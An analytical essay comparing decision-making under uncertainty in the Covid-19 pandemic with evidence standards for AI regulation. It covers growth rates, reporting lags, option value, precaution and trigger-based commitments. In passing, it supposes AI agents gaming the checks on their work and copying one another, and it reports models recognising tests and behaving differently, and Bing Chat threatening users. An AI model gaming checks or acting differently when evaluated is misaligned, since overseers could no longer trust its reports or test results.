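One possible exception is AI agents that work in teams and can copy one another. Suppose one agent finds a way to cheat by gaming the check on its work instead of doing the task, and each agent that sees this has a 40 percent chance of doing the same. A cheater seen by three honest agents would lead 1.2 of them to cheat on average, and the cheating would spread. If only two saw it, the average would be 0.8, and the cheating would die out.

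The numbers are invented, but they show that a reproduction number for cheating would depend on how a company connects its agents. The company could cut the links between agents or shut them all down, which no health service could do with infected people. Harm that does not involve agents copying one another would have no reproduction number.

### Growth that people pay for

The virus spread without anyone's help, whereas AI improves because companies buy chips, build data centres and hire researchers. Customers pay for part of this. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and notes that more revenue means more money for computing. If customers or investors lost interest, growth would slow even without a new law. A government can also act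 on a few companies and chip suppliers far more easily than it can change how millions of people meet.

People's reactions can also speed growth up. In March 2020, frightening news led people to stay at home, which slowed the epidemic. News of a powerful new model may instead lead investors to put in more money and rival companies to spend more. AI has no automatic check similar to that voluntary caution, so people would have to decide to slow it.

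Growth in AI also brings benefits, unlike growth in infections. Amodei expects AI to produce drugs for diseases that have never been treated successfully, and worries more that regulators will delay such uses than that they will miss the risks. Amodei heads a company that sells AI, but the point does not depend on the forecast. Preventing an infection was almost always good in itself, whereas a rule that holds back a capability also holds back its good uses, and the benefits lost may grow as quickly as the capability does.

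### A slowdown or a feedback loop

Epidemics slow down when the virus runs out of people to infect, and AI progress could slow down if it runs short of money, computing power or ideas. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that the faster recent growth in time horizons may be a one-time effect. Companies had been using far less computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, and could make quick gains by closing the gap. After that, growth would return to its older, slower trend, and the temporary speedup would have brought progress forward by less than a year.

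*gw's Shortform* (2026) explains OpenAI's falling loss in a similar way. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, so when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of delayed research and unused computing power all at once. Gains of this kind last only until the backlog is used up.

Progress may also be narrower than it looks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of capability and found no acceleration in one, which allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. If gains come mainly where companies train for them, growth may slow as companies run out of tasks that a computer can check.

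AI may instead speed up its own development. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of Anthropic's current acceleration. Progress comes from more computing power and from discoveries that let companies use it more efficiently. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if each used to contribute half, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, discoveries have to come three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress.

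Discoveries need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much work. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because the easiest discoveries are made first and later ones take more effort. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is weak evidence in the same direction.

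Growth in AI could then become faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, because better models help build better models. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 20 percent less time than the last. About ten doublings would fit into 18 months, a thousandfold increase. If each took 20 percent longer instead, three and a half doublings would fit, an elevenfold increase. Cotra says that simply extrapolating the feedback implies superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. This extrapolation is fragile because the diminishing returns that raise the estimate of AI's help could also stop the acceleration.

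The case for a slowdown over the next year is the weaker of the two. The one-time effect has not yet brought growth in time horizons back to its older trend. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration in that time. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and there is little evidence either way beyond a year.

### AI's reporting lag

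Officials in 2020 saw infections about two weeks late. People outside AI companies also see capabilities late, because companies have their strongest models before anyone else can test them. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is released, needs at least one or two weeks to measure it, and doesn't measure some models.

The lag can hide a change in the rate of growth as well as the current level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once and otherwise continued at the old rate. The acceleration is much clearer when the company's unreleased models are included. Governments made a comparable mistake in early 2020 when they relied on a doubling time that was too long.

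Assessments of AI lag by more time than infection data did early in the pandemic, but by fewer doublings. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed. If the leading time horizon doubles every four months, it would have slightly less than doubled by then. In March 2020, two-week-old infection data could show a sixteenth of the true number. The full AI lag is longer if a model was already in use inside the company before the assessment date.

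In February 2020 no one knew how many people in Britain had the virus. Anthropic, by contrast, knows how its unreleased models perform and could tell a government immediately. It told METR that it redacted information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable argument against publishing everything, but a much weaker one against informing a regulator in confidence.

Disclosure would not solve the whole problem, because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor, whose work METR summarises, had AI agents examine 19 tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Swab tests for Covid-19 could miss an infection, but testing did not change how the virus behaved.

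## When waiting for better evidence is worth its cost

Fast growth is an argument against waiting, but not a conclusive one. Evidence improves with time, and a government that reacts to every alarm will close schools for outbreaks that would have died out anyway. If ministers know how likely the threat is, they can use simple arithmetic to decide when to act. Otherwise they need another rule, and economists and philosophers disagree about which.

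### The threshold for acting

Suppose a measure costs 10 units, in lost income and schooling for example, until better evidence arrives. If the evidence shows that the threat was never real, the government lifts the measure and pays nothing more. If the threat is real, not having the measure costs 200 more units. Let p be the probability that the threat is real. The measure then prevents 200p units of harm on average, so it is worth taking when

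200p > 10, or p > 5 percent.

The threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the harm it can prevent.

If a government acts whenever p is just above 5 percent, about 19 of every 20 alarms will be false. The 20 measures together cost 200 units, as much as the one real threat would have cost. A sensible policy can therefore look like a long series of overreactions, and the number of false alarms is little help in judging it without the cost of each one.

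Now suppose that the measure is irreversible, so it costs 100 units whatever the evidence later shows. The threshold for acting rises to 50 percent. A 20 percent chance of a real threat would justify the temporary measure but not the permanent one. Whether there is "enough evidence" to act, on a virus or on AI, therefore depends on the action being considered.

If the avoidable harm doubles again, to 400 units, both thresholds halve, to 2.5 and 25 percent. In an epidemic, the harm can double this way just because evidence is slow to arrive. Suppose infections double every 3.5 days and the evidence takes two weeks instead of one. The burden of the temporary measure doubles from 10 units to 20, but the avoidable harm quadruples from 200 units to 800, so the threshold for the temporary measure falls from 5 to 2.5 percent. A government should therefore require less evidence before adopting a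 temporary measure when good evidence will take longer to arrive.

These thresholds assume that the measure works. If it has only a 50 percent chance of working, it prevents half as much harm on average, and both thresholds double. The temporary measure is then worth taking only if the chance of a real threat is at least 10 percent, and the permanent one is not worth taking even if the threat is certain.

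### The value of keeping a choice open

The 50 percent threshold compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait and decide later. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), worked out what that possibility is worth when deciding whether to develop wild land. Nobody can restore the land after building on it, but an owner who waits can still build next year. If the owner expects to know more by then, waiting has an extra benefit because the later decision can use the new information. Economists call this benefit option value, and even someone who doesn't mind risk should count it. Claude Henry reached a similar result independently in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974), showing that planners who replace an uncertain future with its average choose the irreversible course too often.

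Suppose the government in the example waits for the evidence and takes the permanent measure only if the threat is real. Because of the delay, the measure then prevents 140 units of harm instead of 200. Waiting gains p × (140 − 100), or 40p, on average, while acting now gains 200p − 100. Acting now is better only if p is above 62.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if the government couldn't decide later.

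How far the threshold rises depends on how much a late measure can still prevent. If it could prevent all 200 units, there would be no reason to act before the evidence arrived. If it could prevent no more than the 100 units it costs, the option to decide later would be worthless and the threshold would return to 50 percent. A rapidly spreading virus can move a country most of the way from the first situation to the second in a few weeks.

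Option value is often an argument for delay, but it can equally favour acting. A country that lets a virus spread gives up the choice of containing it, just as an owner who builds on wild land gives up the choice of preserving it. Robert Pindyck described the same conflict in climate policy in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy* (2000). Money spent on cutting emissions can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild, which favours waiting, but greenhouse gases stay in the air for a very long time, which favours acting. Since both acting and waiting can close off options, policymakers have to estimate which loss is larger and how soon better evidence will come.

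A cheap temporary measure can keep both options open. Suppose the government pays 10 units to hold off the harm until the evidence arrives, and takes the permanent measure only if the threat is real. This gains 100p − 10 on average. It beats waiting without protection if p is above about 17 percent, and it beats taking the permanent measure at once if p is below 90 percent. The numbers are invented. The range is wide because 10 units is much less than the loss from either leaving a real threat unchecked or taking the permanent measure unnecessarily. The advantage disappears if the temporary measure turns out to be hard to lift, as some pandemic measures did after 2020.

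### Deciding without probabilities

In January 2020 nobody could have given a reliable probability of a pandemic. Kay (2020) argues in *Coronavirus* that the pandemic was an example of "radical uncertainty", rather than a "black swan" (an event nobody had imagined) or a low-probability event. Experts had long expected a pandemic of some kind, but they had no sound basis for estimating the probability that one would start in a particular year.

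After three months of data, infection and death rates were still less certain than official statistics suggested. Manski (2020), in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty*, reports calculations with Francesca Molinari that used only assumptions they found credible, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested people. They calculated that between 0.4 and 52.5 percent of people in Illinois had caught the virus by 24 April, and that in Italy the disease had killed between 0.1 and 7.7 percent of those infected. Researchers who published single figures had to make stronger assumptions.

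Manski calls this habit "incredible certitude" and finds it in the Imperial College report of 16 March 2020, which pushed Britain and the United States towards stricter measures. The report forecast how different policies would affect hospitals and deaths, and recommended suppressing the virus. It stated that it left out the ethical and economic implications, so in the terms of the example, it included an estimate of the 200 but not the 10.

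Manski prefers a rule called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between the result of a decision and the best result any available option would have produced, given how things turned out. The rule selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, and it doesn't require probabilities.

| Decision | Regret if the threat is not real | Regret if the threat is real |
|---|---|---|
| Take the temporary measure (cost 10) | 10 | 0 |
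| Do without it | 0 | 190 |
| Take the permanent measure (cost 100) | 100 | 0 |
| Do without it | 0 | 100 |

The rule clearly favours the temporary measure and produces a tie on the permanent one. With two options and two possibilities, it always gives the same answer as assuming a 50% chance that the threat is real. This is a weakness, because the rule recommends the temporary measure even when the threat is remote. Anyone can also change the result by adding to the table a far-fetched scenario with enormous harm.

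A government can also apply a measure in some places and not others. Applying the permanent measure in half the country reduces the largest regret from 100 to 50. Manski recommends choosing the places at random, comparing the results and adjusting the share of places under the measure as evidence comes in. Similarly, *COVID-19, uncertainty, and moral experiments* (Klenk and Van de Poel, 2021) argues that policymakers should try things that produce relevant experience instead of deliberating until they are sure. But infected people travel, so a town without restrictions can reinfect its neighbours. This approach therefore suits the details of school or shop rules better than containing a new virus.

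*Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* is more sceptical, arguing that pandemics may be too complex for anyone to list the options, calculate their value and pick the best, so that policy becomes "centralised guesswork" with a danger of very large errors. This is a good reason for a government to take steps it can correct, but not to wait, because a national decision to do nothing is also centralised guesswork.

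*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND research institute, sets out robust decision making, a method meant to avoid guessing. Analysts simulate a proposed policy under thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for those in which it fails badly, change the policy to deal with them, and simulate it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well under almost all the combinations, even if it is not the best under any one of them. Such a policy often includes a trigger, an observation agreed in advance that sets off a stated action.

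In February 2020, an analyst could have applied this exercise to a plan to isolate only people with symptoms. Whatever the fatality rate, the plan works if people without symptoms rarely infect others and fails if they often do. The exercise would have shown ministers that the plan depended on the rate of transmission from people without symptoms, but not what that rate was.

*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis*, a 2021 journal article by Berger, Berger and colleagues, separates three sources of doubt. Even if a model is right about the process, the outcome may depend on chance. Several models may compete, without agreement on how much weight each deserves. Or all of them may leave out something important. Berger and colleagues argue that even informal use of decision theory would make policy more responsible and transparent, since ministers would have to show which doubts they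 had considered. Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* warns about "the policy maker of one model", who may have picked that model because it supports a decision already made.

### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is older and simpler than these methods. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require action against any possible serious harm, or forbid an activity until its supporters prove it safe.

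In *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens*, Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb (2020) applied a strong version of the precautionary principle to the new coronavirus on 26 January, four days before WHO declared an emergency. They argued that some risks are different in kind because they can end in ruin, a loss with no recovery. If each exposure carries a 1 percent chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 100 exposures is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, and its chance of surviving 500 is below 1 percent. They said governments must not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks. They called for an early, temporary reduction in travel because it would help whatever the virus's properties turned out to be.

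Norman and colleagues' advice was better than their argument for it. Covid-19 was never likely to end humanity, and they got to ruin only by adding up all future pandemics. They also said that nearly all the uncertainty made the problem potentially worse. For example, deaths lag behind cases, which makes a new disease look milder than it is. But mild infections also go uncounted, as Manski describes, which makes a disease look deadlier. In early March WHO reported that 3.4 percent of confirmed cases had died, over three times the death rate among all infected people that Knock and colleagues later estimated for England's first wave. Even without a threat of extinction, a modest chance of a serious pandemic was enough to justify travel restrictions in January if their cost was limited, as in the threshold example. Without a calculation of that kind, Norman and colleagues have no way to tell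 how many false alarms would be too many.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to strong precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm, so a principle that forbids such risks forbids everything. People don't notice this because they look at only one of the risks. In 2020, the principle would have forbidden both letting the virus spread and imposing a lockdown that might delay cancer diagnoses.

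Defenders have replied by narrowing the principle. Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), would have governments choose the option with the least bad worst case only where nobody has reliable probabilities, the worst outcome is unacceptable and people have relatively little to gain by risking it. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), requires consistency, which means that a precaution is not justified if the standard of evidence used to justify it would also rule it out. Sunstein accepts a version limited to catastrophic or irreversible harm.

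These replies keep the principle from causing paralysis, but they bring back much of the weighing it was supposed to replace, because somebody still has to judge which worst cases are realistic. In the example, a rule that looks only at the worst case would favour any measure costing less than 200 units, however unlikely the threat. The Rio version avoids this by including cost. It rejects only the inference from "unproven" to "do nothing", which British officials drew several times in 2020.

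Sunstein's judgement of the virus shows that scepticism about precaution can also go wrong. On 28 February 2020, Sunstein wrote in a Bloomberg column that many people were more frightened than they had reason to be, and within a month argued in another column that the numbers supported strict measures. Sunstein used the same method in both, but the first column considered the risk to most Americans at the time, which was small and doubling every few days.

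### Ioannidis and Lipsitch

Two epidemiologists debated the need for evidence in the American health publication STAT as governments were deciding on lockdowns. On 17 March, John Ioannidis of Stanford University warned in *A fiasco in the making?* that governments were taking drastic decisions without reliable data. He pointed out that tests had missed most infections, so nobody knew how deadly the virus was. The best-measured outbreak was on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship where seven of about 700 infected people had died. After adjusting for the passengers' age and allowing for other uncertainties, Ioannidis thought the fatality rate in the general American population could be between 0.05 and 1 percent. At the low end, he wrote, locking down the world might be "totally irrational". He called for testing random samples of the population.

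Marc Lipsitch of Harvard University replied the next day in *We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19*. He agreed that better data were urgently needed. But doctors could already see the number of severe cases in Wuhan and northern Italy. That number equals the number of infections multiplied by the share that become severe, so if the virus was milder than people feared, many more people must have been infected to fill the same number of intensive-care beds. Without control measures, the number of patients would keep growing.

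Lipsitch had the better argument about March. Evidence is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. Ioannidis's range of fatality rates covers a factor of 20, and infections that double every three days grow 20-fold in 13 days. So a virus at the mild end would have put the same strain on hospitals as one at the severe end, but about two weeks later, as long as enough people were left to infect. Ioannidis also calculated that about 10,000 Americans might die if the fatality rate was 0.3 percent and 1 percent of the population caught the virus. He did not explain what would stop infections at 1 percent, and the United States passed 10,000 deaths in early April.

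The range of possible fatality rates mattered much more for how long strict measures should last. If 60 percent of Americans eventually caught the virus, a fatality rate of 0.05 percent would mean about 100,000 deaths and a rate of 1 percent about two million. Months of lockdown would be very hard to justify at the lower rate. Ioannidis was therefore right that governments needed random samples. He was also right that few governments knew whether particular measures worked. But a temporary measure would have given governments time to collect those samples.

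The first data did not end the argument. In April, Eran Bendavid, Ioannidis and other researchers tested 3,330 people in Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tests were positive. They estimated that the county had 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, which implied a fatality rate below 0.2 percent. But only 1.5 percent of the tests were positive, and by the researchers' own margin of error, the test could give a false positive for up to 1.7 percent of uninfected people, so every positive result could have been wrong. A government that had waited a month for this study would have had to wait longer for an answer.

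### Infection without symptoms

Screening and isolation could achieve more or less depending on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Norman and colleagues raised this possibility in January, noting that such carriers might get through temperature checks at ports. SAGE's minutes of 28 January recorded limited evidence of spread by people without symptoms, but early signs that some was happening.

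Officials had some reason for caution. A widely read letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 30 January described a visitor from Shanghai who had infected colleagues in Germany before feeling ill. German health officials then spoke to the visitor, who turned out to have had mild symptoms at the time. This undermined the best-known case of spread without symptoms, but whether such spread occurred remained uncertain.

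The uncertainty was most dangerous in care homes. The government wanted beds free for Covid-19 patients, so English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes between 17 March and 15 April 2020, many without a test. The inquiry's report on adult social care, which the Cabinet Office released on 20 October 2026, found that by mid-March there was enough evidence of possible spread without symptoms to justify precaution. According to Yates (2026), a mathematician who summarised the findings, the report concluded that homes should have isolated everyone who arrived from hospital. Scotland advised this earlier than the other three nations, and the inquiry called their failure to do so a "significant omission".

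The inquiry was right not to require proof that such spread was common. If one in a hundred of those 25,000 people had carried the virus, 250 infected people would have entered care homes, where the residents were the people it was most likely to kill. Two weeks of isolation is hard on a frail or confused person, but it is temporary. The High Court had already reached a similar conclusion in April 2022, when it ruled the English policy unlawful because ministers had not taken account of the risk from patients without symptoms.

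Paton (2026), in *The Covid Inquiry has a care home blindspot*, objects that research in England and Wales traced only a very small proportion of outbreaks to hospital transfers. Public Health England put the figure at 1.6 percent in 2021. Researchers probably missed some of these outbreaks because there were so few tests, but staff and visitors plausibly brought the virus in more often. The inquiry did not estimate how many infections the omission caused, as EconoTimes' *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Finds Isolation Gap in Care Home Transfers* (2026) notes, and the more than 43,000 deaths involving Covid-19 in UK care homes up to July 2022 are not a count of deaths from transfers. Paton's evidence is a good reason to doubt that isolation would have saved most of these people, but a weaker reason to reject the inquiry's finding, since nobody knew in March 2020 how small the effect would be.

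Advice alone would also have achieved less than the inquiry's wording might suggest. Yates reports that governments did not know which homes had room to isolate people and had not prepared other places for them to go.

Officials wanted strong evidence before they would isolate people without symptoms, but they never asked for evidence that moving those people into care homes was safe. Both decisions involved the same uncertainty. Emptying hospital beds felt like the precaution because officials were thinking about hospitals. This is an example of Sunstein's objection, which officials would have answered by considering the care homes as well.

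### Masks and the air

At the end of February 2020, the US Surgeon General told Americans to stop buying masks, saying that they were not effective for the general public and that health workers needed them. The shortage was a good reason not to recommend surgical masks, but the evidence was too poor to show that masks did not work. Homemade cloth masks did not reduce hospitals' supplies, and US health officials recommended them on 3 April. WHO waited until June to advise governments to encourage them where people could not keep their distance.

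In *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis* (April 2020), Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued for masks on precautionary grounds. They thought masks might help a good deal and would do little harm, so governments should not wait for trials. Critics replied that masks might make people feel safe and take more risks. That was possible, but there was no more evidence for it than for the benefit of masks.

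The later trials suggest a small benefit at best. In a Danish trial of about 6,000 people, 1.8 percent of those advised to wear surgical masks became infected, compared with 2.1 percent of those who were not. The result was compatible with anything from a 46 percent reduction in infections to a 23 percent increase. The trial measured only whether masks protect the wearer, although the main argument for them was that they protect other people. A trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh could measure both effects. Free masks and encouragement raised the share of people wearing masks from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic infections fell by about 9 percent. In 2023 a review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, pooled the available trials and found that promoting masks probably made little or no difference. Cochrane's editor-in-chief then explained that the results were inconclusive and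 did not show that masks don't work.

A 10 percent reduction in transmission would not have stopped the virus from spreading in March 2020, but it could stop cases from growing when R is only 1.05. Cloth masks are cheap and people can easily stop wearing them, so a fair chance of such an effect was enough to justify recommending them. Waiting for a trial first was a mistake. Legal requirements to wear masks for months or years, especially for young children at school, imposed a greater burden and needed better evidence. Governments had time to collect that evidence but ran very few trials.

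Health authorities made a more harmful error about how the virus travels. On 28 March 2020 WHO stated as fact on social media that Covid-19 was not airborne, although airborne spread had been neither proved nor ruled out. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* (2026), on healthcare, found the initial infection-control guidance "flawed" because it concentrated on contact and did not properly consider spread through the air, according to Newswav's *Government’s ‘stay at home’ messaging may have cost thousands of lives*. Hospitals had to prepare for one route or both, and the guidance neglected the less certain one, even though opening a window would have been an easy precaution.

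### When acting without proof was the mistake

Some precautions harmed the people they were meant to protect. Care homes shut out families to keep the virus away from residents. Marsden (2026) reports in *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care* that the inquiry found these restrictions did "immense" harm. Yates adds that inspections and professional visits also fell, which made neglect and abuse harder to notice. Dementia Community's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry publishes report on the care sector (Module 6)* quotes Hallett on people who could not be with dying relatives and still feel "a guilt that they do not deserve to carry".

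A short ban on visits to care homes was reasonable in March 2020, when the homes had few tests and little protective equipment. It fits the threshold example as long as the harm is small and temporary. But for someone with a year to live, several months without family is a large and permanent loss. The ban did more harm each week it lasted, so continuing it should have required increasingly strong evidence.

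The clearest case of acting on too little evidence came on 28 March 2020, when American regulators authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for emergency use in hospital patients with Covid-19. They had laboratory results and a few small studies. The drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, and giving it to patients outside a trial taught doctors almost nothing about whether it worked. Doctors seemed to have little to lose by trying it, because their patients were dying and the drug was familiar.

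British doctors were under the same pressure but took a different approach. From March, the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned hospital patients to one of several possible treatments or to usual care. By early June it had found that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives. After 28 days, 27 percent of patients given the drug had died, compared with 25 percent of those who were not. American regulators withdrew their authorisation for it on 15 June. The next day, the RECOVERY researchers announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, had cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial had treated patients without waiting for proof, and it gave doctors results on both drugs within three months.

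## How much evidence should trigger action on AI

The RECOVERY trial could answer its questions within months because hospitals had thousands of patients and deaths are easy to count. Evidence about dangerous AI is usually harder to get, because the worst harms have not happened, the companies that sell the models hold most of the data, and a model may behave better in a test than in use. Some researchers see these gaps as a reason to delay regulation, while others see them as a reason to start with rules that produce the missing evidence.

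### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give the standard statement of the problem in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit on AI safety. They write that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about the risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not resolve this dilemma.

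How long a government should wait for evidence depends on the risk. Bengio and colleagues find that criminals' use of AI for scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, although nobody has systematic data on how common it is. For biological weapons, much of the evidence comes from tests of whether a model could help someone build one, so a government that required evidence of actual harm would not act until after an attack.

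Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for acting can get weaker as evidence accumulates, because the measure may no longer work by the time the evidence is complete. Their example is lockdowns and border closures, which are easier to justify before a virus has spread beyond containment. That fits New Zealand's border closure better than England's lockdown, which came late but probably still saved many lives. In AI, the argument is strongest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, since no later rule can recall the copies. It is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers.

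### Who produces the evidence

A government that waits for more evidence may not get a representative sample of it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the evidence on AI is biased towards what its producers choose to study and publish. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published an account of the decisions that had caused it, so other developers could not learn from them.

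Researchers also study what is easy to measure. They can fairly easily test whether a model openly insults a group of people, but subtler bias in how it describes them is much harder to detect. Harms that have never happened before leave no data. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped engineers to disregard warnings.

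Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, which have a financial stake in AI regulation, were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at a leading AI conference in 2023. Casper and colleagues compare this with the tobacco industry, whose defenders spent decades asking for more research before any regulation. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should take no action without "reasonably positive evidence".

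The comparison shows that people can call for evidence as a delaying tactic, but it doesn't show that they are doing so in any particular case. Bias can also lead people to overstate the risk. Organisations that exist to study AI risk have a reason to find it, and a company may be content for the public to think its product is alarmingly powerful.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, for example, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban on some kinds of AI model, but it is a poor reason to postpone a duty to register models, assess their risks or report incidents, because those duties produce the missing evidence. They propose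 15 such process measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the UK only one, its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government.

Public health has long worked this way. England made Covid-19 a notifiable disease on 5 March 2020, which required doctors to report cases even without knowing the fatality rate. But doctors could report only the cases they recognised, and a reporting duty for AI would have a similar limit. Companies would write the reports, and Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against putting dangers in writing. The reports may contain the same selective evidence in a standard format unless outsiders can check them. This is why the 15 measures include independent assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

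### The case against early rules

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that the risks behind "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They wanted research on marginal risk, the risk AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a model only repeats what is in a library, restricting it prevents little harm. Casper and colleagues reply that the milestones the article sets for researchers are too vague to tell when they have been reached. They also point out that the article did not disclose that five of the 17 had ties to companies that regulation might affect.

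Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more basic objection in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from AI as capable as people, because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, governments have no probability to use when comparing a measure's cost with the harm it could prevent. They also reject the precautionary principle and argue that governments should avoid basing commitments on speculative estimates.

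The two sides of this debate are closer in practice than they appear. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Science* the same year that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Both positions leave room for reporting duties and outside tests. They differ mainly over restrictions based on harms nobody has observed. Governor Gavin Newsom sided with those who want evidence first when he vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, in 2024, saying the approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science".

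The best argument for Newsom's side is that early rules may be aimed at the wrong danger. Amodei reports that Anthropic has seen this several times with its own voluntary safety policy. When a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, those that turn out to matter very little can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks are not on the list. He gives no data for the figure, and he runs a company that such rules would bind. But Britain's influenza plan misled officials in a similar way in 2020. A legislature may take years to correct a mistake that a company can fix in its own policy within weeks.

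### From transparency to binding tests

Amodei's June 2026 essay offers a way to get some of the benefit of both positions by starting with light rules and tightening them as the evidence improves. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic expected serious risks from AI but could not tell what form they would take or how best to test for them. It therefore supported transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Under these laws, developers would disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents, and lawmakers could later use this information to write more targeted rules.

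He now thinks transparency alone is no longer enough. He was convinced mainly by Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that could find large numbers of serious software flaws by itself. He proposes that a qualified third party test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He would reserve harsher measures for AI that threatens humanity as a whole.

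Anthropic stands to gain from some of this. It already tests its models for these risks, and a large company can bear a fixed compliance cost more easily than a smaller rival. It has also published its own legislative proposal and promised to back it with money. But the government could block Anthropic's models too, and small developers who use little computing power would be exempt. Anthropic's interest is a reason to examine closely who does the testing and where the computing threshold is set. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power is a poor guide to risk, but tolerate it as a criterion for registering models, where a mistake means some unnecessary paperwork. Using it to decide which models need a safety test before release could let a dangerous one through.

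The bigger problem is that Amodei does not describe any advance agreement on what evidence would end the first stage. He judged that Mythos Preview was enough, but another executive could have looked at the same model and asked for another year of transparency. If the next stage also waits until somebody influential feels convinced, it could come too late, which is roughly what happened in Britain between mid-February and 23 March 2020.

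### Triggers agreed in advance

Setting a trigger in advance lets people debate when to act while less depends on the answer. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, set out the best-known version for AI in Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government commits to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X. In a second article, Karnofsky (2024) adds that the developer will delay deployment if the safeguards are not ready. Such commitments appeal to people who doubt the risk because they give up nothing unless the capability appears.

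One of Karnofsky's examples is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company must ensure that ordinary users can't easily get this help from it. To apply the rule, the company first has to measure how much the model helps. It could give untrained people harmless tasks that require similar skills, let half use the model and half use only the internet, and have experts score the results.

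Next, the company has to decide what level of effect counts. Suppose 5 of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 of 20 without it. Even if the model were useless, a gap at least this large in its favor would appear by chance about one time in five. The commitment therefore has to state what happens when the result is unclear. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies did not wait for proof of danger. In September 2024, Karnofsky had written that even the most powerful models could not yet pose such catastrophic risks. Within little more than a year, the companies could no longer be sure of that.

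The actions required once the trigger is met must also be specific. The company might have to filter requests about dangerous biology, check who its users are, and protect the model from theft. If it only had to "take appropriate measures", people would have to argue again about what to do, which the trigger was supposed to settle.

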